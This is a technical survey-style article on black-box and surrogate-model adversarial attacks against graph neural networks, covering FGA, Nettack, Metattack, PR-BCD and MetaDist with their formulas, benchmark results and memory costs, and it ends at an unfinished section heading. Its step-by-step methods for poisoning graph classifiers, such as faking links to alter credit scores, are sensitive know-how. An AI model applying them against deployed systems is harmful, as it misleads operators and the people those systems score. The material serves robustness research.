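# Black-box attacks on graph neural networks by surrogate models and query-based sign gradients, and what they cost

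## Graph neural networks, gradient attacks and what an attacker can see

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data structured as a network, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that follow one another, or atoms joined by bonds. It classifies nodes or whole graphs by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. This improves accuracy when linked nodes tend to share a class, but it also means that changing a few links can alter the prediction for a node whose own features stay the same. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections to several customers with high credit.

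An attacker who can compute the model's gradients, meaning the rate at which its output changes with each input, can easily find damaging links. Outsiders usually can't compute them, so they must either take gradients from a stand-in (surrogate) model or infer the gradients' direction from the attacked (victim) model's answers to queries. Both methods try to recover what an insider can calculate directly, so the insider's calculation comes first.

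### The graph and the model

A graph with $n$ nodes has an $n \times n$ adjacency matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. A second matrix, $X$, holds one row of features per node. In Cora, a citation network used throughout this literature, the nodes are 2,708 machine-learning papers with 5,429 citation links between them. Each row of $X$ records which of 1,433 words a paper contains, and each paper's class is one of seven topics.

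The usual victim is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. With two layers it has the form

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so its own features count along with its neighbours'. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of edges, including the self-link, and normalising by it gives the edge between $i$ and $j$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$. Multiplying $X$ by $\hat A$ therefore replaces each node's features with a weighted sum over its neighbourhood. Training sets the weight matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$. ReLU turns negative values into zeros, and softmax turns the final scores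 into class probabilities, with one row of $Z$ per node. Because $\hat A$ appears twice, a prediction depends on nodes up to two links away.

In node classification, the model receives one graph with labels on a few nodes and predicts the remaining labels. Kipf and Welling used 20 labelled papers per class and minimised the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. In graph classification, each graph in a collection has its own label, such as "toxic" or "harmless" for a molecule, and the model combines its node representations into one prediction. Most published attacks target node classification.

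A node's margin is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. It measures how close the node is to being misclassified, and a negative margin means that it already is. Authors compute the margin from probabilities or from the raw scores before the softmax. This choice affects the margin's size but not its sign, because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

### What the attacker changes

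The basic move is an edge flip, which adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. A perturbation budget caps the number of flips. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) allowed two more flips than the target node has edges, reasoning that well-connected nodes are harder to mislead. Their attack, Nettack, also rejects flips that would visibly distort the distribution of edges per node. For attacks on a whole graph, the budget is generally at most 5% of its edges.

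In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the victim model has been trained, and the model's parameters stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues consider poisoning more realistic for node classification, because the unlabelled nodes are already in the graph during training and an operator would retrain the model when the graph changes. Poisoning is also harder to plan, because each flip also changes the model's parameters.

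A targeted attack is aimed at particular nodes. A direct targeted attack changes the target's own edges, while an indirect one changes only edges elsewhere, whose effect may spread to the target. An untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

### The Fast Gradient Attack

The simplest gradient attack treats the entries of $A$ as real numbers and finds which ones the loss is most sensitive to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) named it the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*. For a target node $t$ with true class $y$, it runs as follows.

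1. Take a trained GCN and compute the target's loss, $L_t=-\ln Z_{t,y}$. A larger loss means a worse prediction.
2. Differentiate the loss with respect to every adjacency entry: $g_{ij}=\partial L_t/\partial A_{ij}$.
3. Average $g_{ij}$ and $g_{ji}$, because an undirected edge occupies both entries, and set the diagonal to zero.
4. Keep only the pairs whose sign permits a flip. A positive gradient calls for a higher entry, which is possible only where there is no edge yet. A negative gradient calls for a deletion, which needs an existing edge.
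5. Flip the remaining pair with the largest absolute gradient.
6. Recompute the gradients on the changed graph and repeat until the budget runs out.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) combines steps 4 and 5 into one score, $g_{ij}(1-2A_{ij})$. The factor $1-2A_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a missing edge and $-1$ for an existing one, so the best pair to flip is always the one with the highest score.

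FGA is crude but effective. On Cora, Chen and colleagues retrained the GCN on each altered graph and counted the edge flips needed per target, recording 20 for each failure. FGA needed an average of 2.54 flips when it could flip any edge, 3.21 when it could flip only the target's own edges, and 6.77 when it could flip only other edges. Random flipping averaged 16.99.

FGA's use of the sign is easy to confuse with a sign gradient, which some black-box attacks estimate by querying the victim. FGA uses the whole gradient, with the sign determining whether to add or delete an edge and the magnitude ranking the candidates. A sign gradient shows only whether the objective rises or falls along a direction, so the attacker has no magnitudes to rank by.

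An untargeted attack needs a single loss for all nodes, and average cross-entropy, the obvious choice, works poorly. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, attacked a GCN on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, with a budget of 1% of the edges. When they maximised average cross-entropy, much of the budget went to nodes whose margin was already negative, where further damage does not reduce the victim's accuracy. They replaced this loss with the hyperbolic tangent of the negated margin, which changes fastest near zero and levels off for nodes far from the boundary on either side. Their alternative losses could double the strength of an attack.

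### Why gradients mislead on yes-or-no edges

A gradient describes an infinitesimal change, and an edge cannot change infinitesimally. A small example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a node's margin is the plain average of three scores, its own and those of two neighbours, and that each score is $+1$. The margin is 1. The attacker considers linking the node to another whose score is $-3$. If the new edge had weight $a$, somewhere between 0 and 1, the margin would be

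$$m(a)=\frac{3-3a}{3+a},\qquad m'(a)=-\frac{12}{(3+a)^2}.$$

At $a=0$ the gradient is $-4/3$. Extending that slope to $a=1$ predicts a margin of $1-4/3=-1/3$, a misclassification, but the true margin is $(1+1+1-3)/4=0$, a tie. The slope flattens to $-3/4$ by $a=1$ because adding weight also increases the total that the average divides by.

The gradient overestimates the effect of adding an edge but underestimates the effect of deleting one, so it can rank the candidates in the wrong order. Suppose the same node has a score of 0 and its neighbours have scores of 4 and $-1$, so that the margin is again 1. If the attacker deletes the edge to the neighbour with score 4, the forecast margin is 0 and the true margin is $-1/2$. If the attacker instead adds an edge to the node with score $-3$, the forecast is still $-1/3$ and the true margin is 0. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore adds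 the edge and gets a tie, when the deletion would have produced an error. With plain averages, this distortion shrinks as nodes gain neighbours, to about 1% at a hundred neighbours. The GCN's square-root weights and ReLU make it less predictable.

Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual change in loss for entries of $A$. The two often disagreed. Sometimes they even had opposite signs, so the slope must have changed direction partway through the flip. Nettack avoids this problem by computing the exact effect of each candidate flip on a simplified GCN without the ReLU. In Zügner and colleagues' experiments on a network of political blogs, 41% of targets kept their correct class after a gradient attack and 6% after Nettack. On Cora the figures were 3% and 1%. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 20 flips per target and found that a direct FGA slightly outperformed Nettack on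 political blogs, with 86% success against 83%, so the gradient's approximation error does not determine which attack does better.

A repair that needs less computation keeps the gradient but samples it at several points. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, note that the true effect of a flip is the integral of the gradient from 0 to 1, which they approximate by averaging gradients at intermediate edge weights. In the first example above, averaging at weights of 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 gives $-0.93$, while the true change is $-1$ and the starting gradient is $-1.33$. Doing this for every pair of nodes would take too much computation, so Liu and colleagues first shortlist candidates by their ordinary gradients. The shortlist can still exclude a good flip whose starting gradient is misleading.

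They also found a source of error that affects only attackers who use a surrogate. Retraining the surrogate from new random weights changes its gradients. Across 500 retrainings, one edge had an average gradient of about 0.007 and another about 0.004, and attacking the first did more damage. However, the two gradient distributions overlapped, so a single training run could rank the edges in the wrong order.

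### What the attacker can see

FGA needs the victim's parameters, or something that can replace them. The levels of access run from there down to nothing.

| What the attacker gets from the victim | What it allows | Usual name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, with training data and labels | Exact gradients | White-box |
| Training data and labels only | Training a surrogate and differentiating that | Gray-box |
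| Scores of all classes for each query (soft-label) | Measuring how far a trial flip moves the margin | Black-box |
| Predicted class for each query (hard-label) | Seeing whether a trial flip changes the class | Black-box |
| No labels and no answers | Working from the graph and features alone | Black-box |

The order is for convenience, since access to labels and access to queries are separate. Someone who has the training labels of a public citation network may be unable to query the victim model, while a customer of a commercial classifier may query it freely without seeing any training labels.

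Authors apply "black-box" to several of these rows, and sometimes to a setting that matches none of them, so the term is of little use without knowing what the attacker was given. Jin and colleagues use it for an attacker who lacks parameters and training labels but may query for scores or classes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the missing parameters and labels and does not mention queries. For Chen and colleagues, a black-box attack means computing flips on a GCN and trying them on a different method, such as DeepWalk, which learns node representations from random walks. That attacker has labels to train the GCN with, so most other authors would call the attack gray-box. The attacker in Zügner and Günnemann's work doesn't know the victim's parameters, outputs or architecture but does know the training labels, so Jin and colleagues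 classify the attack as gray-box. FGA is white-box in the survey by Jin and colleagues and gray-box in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, who ran it on a surrogate.

Nearly all these settings also assume that the attacker sees the whole graph and every node's features. Zügner and colleagues tested a weaker assumption on Cora by giving Nettack only the part of the graph nearest the target. With 10% of the graph, direct attacks still did significant damage, though they took more flips than with the full graph. Indirect attacks needed about 75% of the graph.

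### Four costs, and why memory grows fastest

Attackers with different levels of access need different combinations of flips, queries, computing time and memory. A flip is a change to an edge in the graph, which someone may notice or the attacker may be unable to make. Queries are requests for the victim's predictions, which an operator can charge for, limit or log. Computing time includes training any surrogate and searching for flips. Memory determines whether the attack can run on a given machine. With full access, FGA uses few flips and no queries, and each flip takes a small fraction of a second on a graph the size of Cora, but its main weakness is the memory it needs.

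Computing the gradients takes more memory than classifying nodes because it also involves edges that do not exist. To classify nodes, a GCN only has to add up features along existing edges, so it can store $A$ as a list of edges, and as Kipf and Welling point out, memory then grows in proportion to their number. An absent edge contributes nothing to the prediction, but its gradient is generally not zero. That gradient indicates what would happen if the edge were added, which an attacker needs to know when choosing edges to add. Computing all the gradients therefore means representing all $n^2$ entries of $A$ explicitly, so doubling the number of nodes quadruples the memory.

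For Cora that is about 7.3 million entries, which is trivial. PubMed has 389 million, and Geisler and colleagues put the memory needed to attack its dense matrix at around 20 GB, because the computation holds several arrays of that size at once. The citation graph OGB-arXiv has 169,343 nodes and about 1.2 million edges, but its dense matrix has 28.7 billion entries. One copy takes 107 GiB at four bytes per entry. Ngo and colleagues, whose graphics cards had 44 GB, could not run FGA on it.

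Attackers can avoid the full matrix by considering only some pairs of nodes. When there is a single target, most pairs are irrelevant. In a two-layer GCN, an edge between two nodes that are both more than two links from the target has no effect on it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, therefore compute gradients on a small subgraph around the target. An untargeted attack can't be restricted to one neighbourhood, so Geisler and colleagues sample a random block of matrix entries, compute gradients only for those, keep the promising ones and redraw the rest. The extra memory then depends on the size of the block. On small graphs, this matched the dense attack over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, but the method let them attack all the nodes of a 2.5-million-node graph at once.

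## The case for attacking a surrogate model

The argument for using a surrogate model is that the attacker already has most of what determines the victim's behaviour. Two GNNs trained on the same graph, features and labels learn similar functions, and both use a node's neighbours, which Zügner and Günnemann call a major vulnerability. This vulnerability comes more from the design and the data than from one set of parameters, so an edge that misleads the surrogate should usually mislead the victim too. If so, the attacker can do all the work offline without querying the victim, and the operator cannot limit or log it.

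The argument assumes that the attacker has the data. Zügner and Günnemann tested this on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora with 2,810 papers. Changing 10% of the edges raised the victim's misclassification rate from 16.6% to 21.2% when the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes, and to 34.5% when the attacker saw the whole graph. Attackers with less data still use a surrogate when they cannot compute the victim's gradients. *Blackknife* (2026), for example, describes a surrogate built from only the links visible around the target.

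A surrogate gives an attacker gradients, but they can be inaccurate for edges, which are either present or absent. The gradients also don't automatically account for the victim's retraining, and computing them can take a lot of memory. Nettack, Metattack and PR-BCD each address one of these problems.

### Nettack: exact scores on a simpler model

Nettack's exact scores depend on the surrogate that Zügner and colleagues chose, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. With no nonlinearity between them, the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$:

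$$Z'=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A^2XW\right).$$

The attacker trains this model on the known labels and then keeps $W$ fixed. Edge flips change neither $X$ nor $W$, so the attacker computes the product $C=XW$ once. Each row of $C$ holds the class scores that one node contributes to its surroundings, and the target's scores are a weighted sum of those rows. The softmax can be ignored, because it shifts the logarithm of every class's probability by the same amount and so cancels out of any difference between classes. For a target $t$ with true class $y$, the margin is therefore

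$$m_t=\min_{c\neq y}\sum_v[\hat A^2]_{tv}\,(C_{vy}-C_{vc}).$$

Edges affect this formula only through row $t$ of $\hat A^2$. Nettack computes the margin each permitted flip would produce, makes the flip that gives the lowest margin, and repeats this on the changed graph until the budget runs out.

Squaring the matrix again for each candidate would take far too long. Zügner and colleagues avoid this by writing out a single entry:

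$$[\hat A^2]_{tv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t\tilde d_v}}\left(\frac{\tilde a_{tv}}{\tilde d_t}+\frac{a_{tv}}{\tilde d_v}+\sum_k\frac{a_{tk}a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}\right).$$

Here $a$ denotes entries of $A$, and $\tilde a$ and $\tilde d$ include the self-links. The first two terms cover the direct link between $t$ and $v$, and the sum covers paths through a shared neighbour $k$. Flipping the edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes only their two degrees and the entry $a_{mn}$, so only the terms for $k=m$ and $k=n$ in the sum can change. Nettack subtracts the old values of these terms, adds the new ones and rescales, which takes a fixed number of operations per entry however large the graph is.

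A four-node example illustrates the formula. Suppose the target $t$ has one neighbour, $a$, and elsewhere in the graph $b$ has one neighbour, $c$. There are two classes, and each node's score for the target's true class minus its score for the other class is $+1$ for $t$ and $a$ and $-3$ for $b$ and $c$. Every node has degree 2 with its self-link, so row $t$ of $\hat A^2$ gives weight 1/2 to $t$ and 1/2 to $a$, and the margin is 1. If the attacker links $t$ to $b$, the weights become 0.39 for $t$, 0.34 for $a$, 0.22 for $b$ and 0.14 for $c$. The margin falls to about $-0.35$, so $t$ is misclassified. Without the contribution from $c$, whose links the attacker did not change, the margin would have stayed slightly positive.

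Nettack can also change features, such as the words in a paper. The effect of these changes is easier to compute because, for a given competing class, the margin is linear in $X$, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a change. On the surrogate, Zügner and colleagues found that changing edges did more damage than changing features. Combining the two caused an error with only about three changes.

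Before scoring a flip, Nettack checks that the result would look plausible. For edges, it fits one power law to the degrees of the original graph and another to those of the altered graph, then tests whether a single power law would describe both equally well. The threshold is so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. For features, it permits a new word only if it tends to occur alongside words the paper already contains. Without this check, Nettack's changes to neural-network papers included the word "david", which no paper in that class contained. With it, typical choices were "bayesian" and "inference". The degree test can be updated in constant time, so the checks add little to the running time.

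Zügner and colleagues give the total running time as

$$O\big(\Delta\cdot|\mathcal A|\cdot(N\cdot h_t+D)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the budget, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of nodes the attacker controls, $N$ the number of nodes in the graph, $h_t$ the size of the target's two-link neighbourhood and $D$ the number of features. In a direct attack the attacker controls only the target. On Cora-ML, a target with four edges has a budget of six flips and 2,809 possible partners for each, so Nettack scores about 17,000 candidate edges. By Geisler and colleagues' accounting, the extra memory beyond that of the model grows only with the number of flips.

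These savings depend on having a single target and few controlled nodes. Zügner and Günnemann tried Nettack on a whole graph by picking a random target for each flip and letting the attack change edges anywhere. Time and memory then grew with the cube of the number of nodes, and the attack did not finish within three days on Cora-ML.

Nettack's scores are also exact only for the surrogate. Geisler and colleagues compared Nettack on Cora-ML with an attack that follows the victim's gradients, and found the gradient attack slightly stronger for every architecture and budget they tried. They attribute the difference to Nettack's linear surrogate. This suggests that estimating a change's effect on the victim can work better than computing it exactly on a simplified model, although the gap was small and their attacker knew the victim's parameters. Linear surrogates remain in use. *HeTa* (2025)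 describes one in an attack that adds fake nodes to graphs with several types of link.

### Metattack: differentiating through training

Nettack keeps the surrogate's weights fixed while it chooses flips, but a victim that trains on the poisoned graph will learn different weights. Zügner and Günnemann measured the effect by changing 25% of the edges in Cora-ML. Weights learned from the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one, while weights learned from the poisoned graph gave only 52% even on the clean graph. Nearly all the damage came from training on the poisoned graph, so an attacker who wants to lower accuracy across a graph has to predict how each flip will change what the model learns.

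This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another:

$$\max_{A'}\ L_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(\theta^*(A'),A'\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(A')=\arg\min_\theta L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta,A').$$

The inner problem is the model's training on the altered graph $A'$, and the outer one is the attacker's choice of that graph. Metattack, Zügner and Günnemann's algorithm, replaces the inner problem with a fixed number $T$ of training steps, each of which is differentiable. With plain gradient descent and learning rate $\alpha$, a step is

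$$\theta_{s+1}=\theta_s-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_s,A).$$

The final weights $\theta_T$ therefore depend on $A$ through every step. The meta-gradient is the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the graph, with this dependence included:

$$\frac{dL_{\mathrm{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

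The first term is the ordinary gradient, which FGA uses. The second measures how the flip would change the learned weights, and the attacker must work backwards through all $T$ steps to compute it.

The ordinary gradient misses the effect of an edge weight on training, as a model with one weight $\theta$ shows. Let the prediction be $\theta a$, where $a$ is an edge weight, and let training minimise $(1-\theta a)^2/2$. One gradient descent step from $\theta=0$ with learning rate $\alpha$ gives $\theta_1=\alpha a$, so the trained model predicts $\alpha a^2$. The true derivative with respect to $a$ is $2\alpha a$, but the ordinary gradient treats $\theta_1$ as a constant and gives half that, $\alpha a$.

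The attacker also needs labels to define the loss, but the labels of the nodes under attack are unknown. Zügner and Günnemann offer two substitutes. Meta-Train maximises the loss on the labelled training nodes, on the reasoning that a model that fits its training data badly will probably generalise badly. Meta-Self first trains a surrogate on the clean graph and treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes, known as pseudo-labels, as their true classes.

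1. Train the surrogate, which is Nettack's linear GCN, on the clean graph and record its pseudo-labels.
2. Start again from random weights and train for $T$ steps on the current graph. Zügner and Günnemann used 100.
3. Compute the loss against the pseudo-labels and differentiate it back through those steps to obtain a meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
4. Reverse the sign for existing edges, as in FGA, and flip the permitted pair with the highest score.
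5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Steps 2 and 3 take up most of the computation because they run again for every flip. A 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 399 flips, which require almost 40,000 training steps. Zügner and Günnemann put the time for each meta-gradient at $O(T\cdot N^2)$ and the memory at $O(N^2+T\cdot|\theta|)$, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. The second memory term comes from storing the weights at every step so that the attacker can backpropagate through training.

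They tested two ways of avoiding the backward pass through training. The first-order approximation treats the final weights as constants, which leaves only the ordinary gradient. A better approximation, called A-Meta, adds up the ordinary gradients from every training step. It can use the training labels, the pseudo-labels or both. The table shows the share of nodes misclassified by a GCN trained on each poisoned graph, with 5% of edges changed.

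| Gradient used | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean graph) | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| First-order | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| A-Meta, training labels | 21.8% | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| A-Meta, both kinds of label | 20.7% | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| Full meta-gradient, training labels (Meta-Train) | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Full meta-gradient, pseudo-labels (Meta-Self) | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

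The first-order approximation had almost no effect, which fits the finding that the attack does its damage through training. A-Meta recovered much of the attack's effect, though which labels worked better depended on the dataset. It needs no second derivatives and does not store the weights from each step, so its memory use falls to $O(N^2)$. Its running time grows as before because it still computes a gradient for every pair of nodes at every step.

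The memory saving also matters less as graphs grow. On Cora-ML, a linear surrogate has about 20,000 weights (2,879 features times 7 classes). Storing 100 copies takes 2 million numbers, compared with 7.9 million for the matrix of node pairs. On PubMed, which has 500 features and three classes, the stored weights would be negligible beside a matrix of 389 million entries. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that an ordinary graphics card could handle graphs of up to roughly 20,000 nodes. They attacked PubMed using A-Meta with 30 training steps and raised the misclassification rate from 13.8% to 16.4%.

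Training for fewer steps would save time, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) suggests this for poisoning larger graphs. The evidence on how it affects attack strength is mixed. When Zügner and Günnemann cut training from 100 steps to 10, Meta-Self became weaker on Citeseer (29.9%) and PolBlogs (17.4%) but stronger on Cora-ML (29.7%).

Meta-gradients are not specific to node classification. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies them to models that predict missing links.

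### PR-BCD: a small block of edges at a time

Zügner and Günnemann noted that only a fraction of node pairs are promising candidates and that filtering out the rest would drastically reduce the computing resources needed, but they left this to later work. Geisler and colleagues' block-sampling attack, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), avoids listing all the pairs.

PR-BCD gives each pair in the block a probability of being flipped, which starts near zero. During the search, these probabilities also determine fractional edge weights. A missing edge with flip probability $p$ has weight $p$, and an existing edge has weight $1-p$. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the pairs in the block and uses it to adjust their probabilities. A projection step then enforces the budget. If the probabilities add up to more than the permitted number of flips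 $\Delta$, the attacker subtracts the same amount from each, sets any negative results to zero and caps the rest at one. For example, with a budget of two flips and probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the sum is 2.6, and subtracting 0.15 from each brings it down to 2.

Random new pairs replace those whose probability has fallen to zero. If too few have dropped out, PR-BCD also removes the remaining pairs with the lowest probabilities, so that half the block is new. After a set number of rounds the block stops changing, and the remaining rounds refine its probabilities. The attacker then converts the probabilities into whole edges. One candidate solution flips the $\Delta$ most probable pairs, and others are drawn at random according to the probabilities. The attacker keeps whichever performs best (*Poisoning × Evasion*, 2023). The fractional edges bring back the mismatch between gradients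 and real flips, and Geisler and colleagues recommend checking how much the conversion weakens the attack.

A block of $b$ pairs takes $O(b)$ extra memory. The block must be larger than the budget, so if the budget is a fixed share of the edges, memory grows with the number of edges rather than the square of the number of nodes. Running $E$ rounds takes $O(E\cdot b\log b)$ time. Each round updates every probability in the block, so the number of rounds does not depend on the budget. A 1% budget on OGB-arXiv allows about 11,700 flips. FGA would need a new gradient for each flip, while Geisler and colleagues ran PR-BCD for 500 rounds.

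On OGB-arXiv they used a block of 10 million pairs, out of 14.3 billion. Even if every round had replaced the entire block, 500 rounds would have covered only about a third of the pairs. The search still works because it does not need the single best set of edges, only a sufficiently harmful one. Their measurements for attacks on a whole graph with a GCN were:

| Graph | Nodes | Block size | Peak memory | Time per round |
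| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 1 million | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 2.5 million | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 10 million | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

They estimated that the equivalent attack on the full matrix of OGB-arXiv would need about 1 TB of memory. Their timings are less clear. At 1.55 seconds a round, 500 rounds take about 13 minutes, but elsewhere in the paper they report less than two minutes for training and attacking together. They say the slower figures include preparation and clean-up.

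To attack a single target, PR-BCD draws its block only from node pairs that include the target. The GNN then becomes the main constraint, because classifying one node can involve a large part of a big graph. Geisler and colleagues therefore attacked PPRGo, a GNN that replaces repeated averaging over neighbours with a single weighted sum over a short list of relevant nodes. On a citation graph of 111 million nodes, the attack used less than 3 GB of memory and took about 15 seconds a round, and 30 rounds were enough.

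GR-BCD is a greedy version of PR-BCD that flips the node pairs with the largest gradients in each block, then moves to the next block. It works with blocks smaller than the budget, but it rarely reverses a bad flip. It did about as well as PR-BCD against a plain GCN, but was clearly weaker against a GNN that averages neighbours robustly. With 10% of the edges of Cora-ML changed, the robust model kept 74.9% accuracy under GR-BCD and 69.0% under PR-BCD.

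Geisler and colleagues designed PR-BCD for an attacker who has the victim's parameters, but it needs only a differentiable model, so a surrogate also works. In most of their whole-graph experiments, they computed the edge flips on a plain GCN and applied them to other models. They consider this inferior to attacking the victim directly, and warn that such transferred attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is. *Poisoning × Evasion* also uses the block method in poisoning attacks that account for retraining, so that they can reach larger graphs.

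### What pseudo-labels get wrong

PR-BCD reduces the number of pairs the attacker must consider. Another line of work keeps Metattack's resource-intensive procedure and tries to do more damage with each flip. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) study an attacker who typically knows the victim's architecture and training data but not its trained parameters, and who wants to lower accuracy across the graph. They find two faults in Metattack's pseudo-labels. The labels are hard, so a node that the surrogate assigns to a class with 51% confidence counts the same as one it assigns with 99%, and the surrogate's errors become targets. The labels are also static, because they come from the clean graph and the attacker keeps using them after hundreds of flips have changed what a model would learn.

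A third fault is that the cross-entropy loss wastes flips on nodes that are already misclassified, as it did in Geisler and colleagues' evasion attacks. Peng and Xu credit the paper on GraD, a 2023 attack, with identifying this problem for meta-gradients. GraD's loss uses the true class's probability instead of its logarithm, which concentrates the gradient on undecided nodes.

Peng and Xu's own attack, MetaDist, uses two models. The teacher begins as a surrogate trained on the clean graph, and the student is a surrogate retrained on the altered graph before each flip. The attack looks for the flip that will push their predictions furthest apart. It measures the distance by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

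$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class $c$. The teacher's full set of probabilities takes the place of the hard labels.

With two classes, the effect of this loss is easy to calculate. Let $p$ and $q$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities for the class the teacher prefers. The total size of the gradient with respect to the student's raw scores is $2(1-q)$ for cross-entropy and $2q(1-q)$ for GraD. For the reverse KL divergence it is GraD's value multiplied by the gap between the two models' log-odds, $|\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}|$. If the teacher is 99% sure, the values are:

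| Student's probability for the teacher's class | Cross-entropy | GraD | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (still correct) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 (confidently wrong) | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Peng and Xu argue that the larger gradients give a better signal-to-noise ratio and so a more reliable choice of edge. But the attack takes the highest-scoring flip, so multiplying every score by the same number would not change its choice. The ranking changes because the multiplier differs between nodes. If the teacher were only 60% sure, the value for an undecided student would fall from 2.30 to 0.20, so doubtful labels carry much less weight. The peak also moves from $q=0.5$ to about 0.4 when the teacher is 99% sure, so the attack continues to push nodes after they have crossed the boundary. This fits Peng and Xu's observation that MetaDist's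 errors were mostly very confident, while GraD's clustered between 40% and 70% confidence.

MetaDist updates the teacher once per flip, using the gradient from the end of the student's training, and the teacher then makes new predictions on the altered graph. Without this update, the teacher would be making predictions about a graph unlike the one it was trained on. Peng and Xu keep the update small because a fully retrained teacher would match the student and leave no disagreement to maximise.

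In the tests, the attack could change up to 5% of the edges, and the victim was a GCN trained from scratch on each poisoned graph. The table gives the victim's accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8% | 72.1% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Metattack (Meta-Self) | 75.2% | 68.3% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| GraD | 69.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% |
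| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 68.1% | 73.8% |
| MetaDist with a static teacher | 68.4% | 61.5% | 72.4% | 76.3% |
| MetaDist with ordinary KL divergence | 75.0% | 67.4% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

MetaDist was the strongest attack on all four graphs, but its lead over the next best ranged from 1.6 points on Cora-ML to 6 on PolBlogs. The runner-up on Cora-ML was the gradient-averaging attack by Liu and colleagues, at 75.4%. The choice of loss mattered most. Replacing the reverse KL divergence with the ordinary one weakened the attack by 5 to 10 points, while updating the teacher strengthened it by 1 to 4. With a static teacher, MetaDist was slightly weaker than GraD on CiteSeer, so soft labels and the new loss do not beat GraD's simpler correction on every graph.

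Results for the same attack can differ between papers by as much as some of these gains. Zügner and Günnemann's figures for Meta-Self on Cora-ML imply an accuracy of 75.5%, five points lower than in Peng and Xu's rerun. The two results are not directly comparable, because Peng and Xu used an ordinary GCN as the surrogate while Zügner and Günnemann used a linear one, and Peng and Xu's clean accuracy was about two points higher.

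Peng and Xu report no running times, only that they used a single RTX 4090D graphics card. For each flip, MetaDist adds one teacher update and one round of predictions to Metattack's routine. These additions should take little compute compared with the retraining. MetaDist still retrains the student for every flip and differentiates through that training, and all four test graphs have only a few thousand nodes.

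## Surrogates built without labels or copied from the victim

Nettack, Metattack and MetaDist all rely on the victim's training labels, which an outsider rarely has. Xu, Sun and colleagues point out in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* that most real networks are unlabelled and that collecting enough labels is expensive. Their example is a bank that predicts credit risk from a network of loans between its users. Only the bank's staff use the model, so a customer who wants a better score sees neither labels nor predictions.

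Xu and colleagues respond by using no surrogate. They choose the flips that most change the normalised adjacency matrix, since graph models generally multiply by some version of it. For a GCN, they maximise the size of $\hat A'^k-\hat A^k$, where $\hat A'$ is the altered matrix and $k$ is the number of links over which information travels. To cover models that normalise the matrix differently, they maximise a lower bound that depends only on its eigenvalues, which are the same for every normalisation they consider. The attack lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, by 5.5% in node classification and 29.5% in graph classification. However, a flip can change the matrix a lot without pushing any node towards another class. Gradients measure that push. An attacker who wants gradients without the training labels can invent labels, work from a small labelled part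 of the graph, or get labels from the victim.

### Inventing labels

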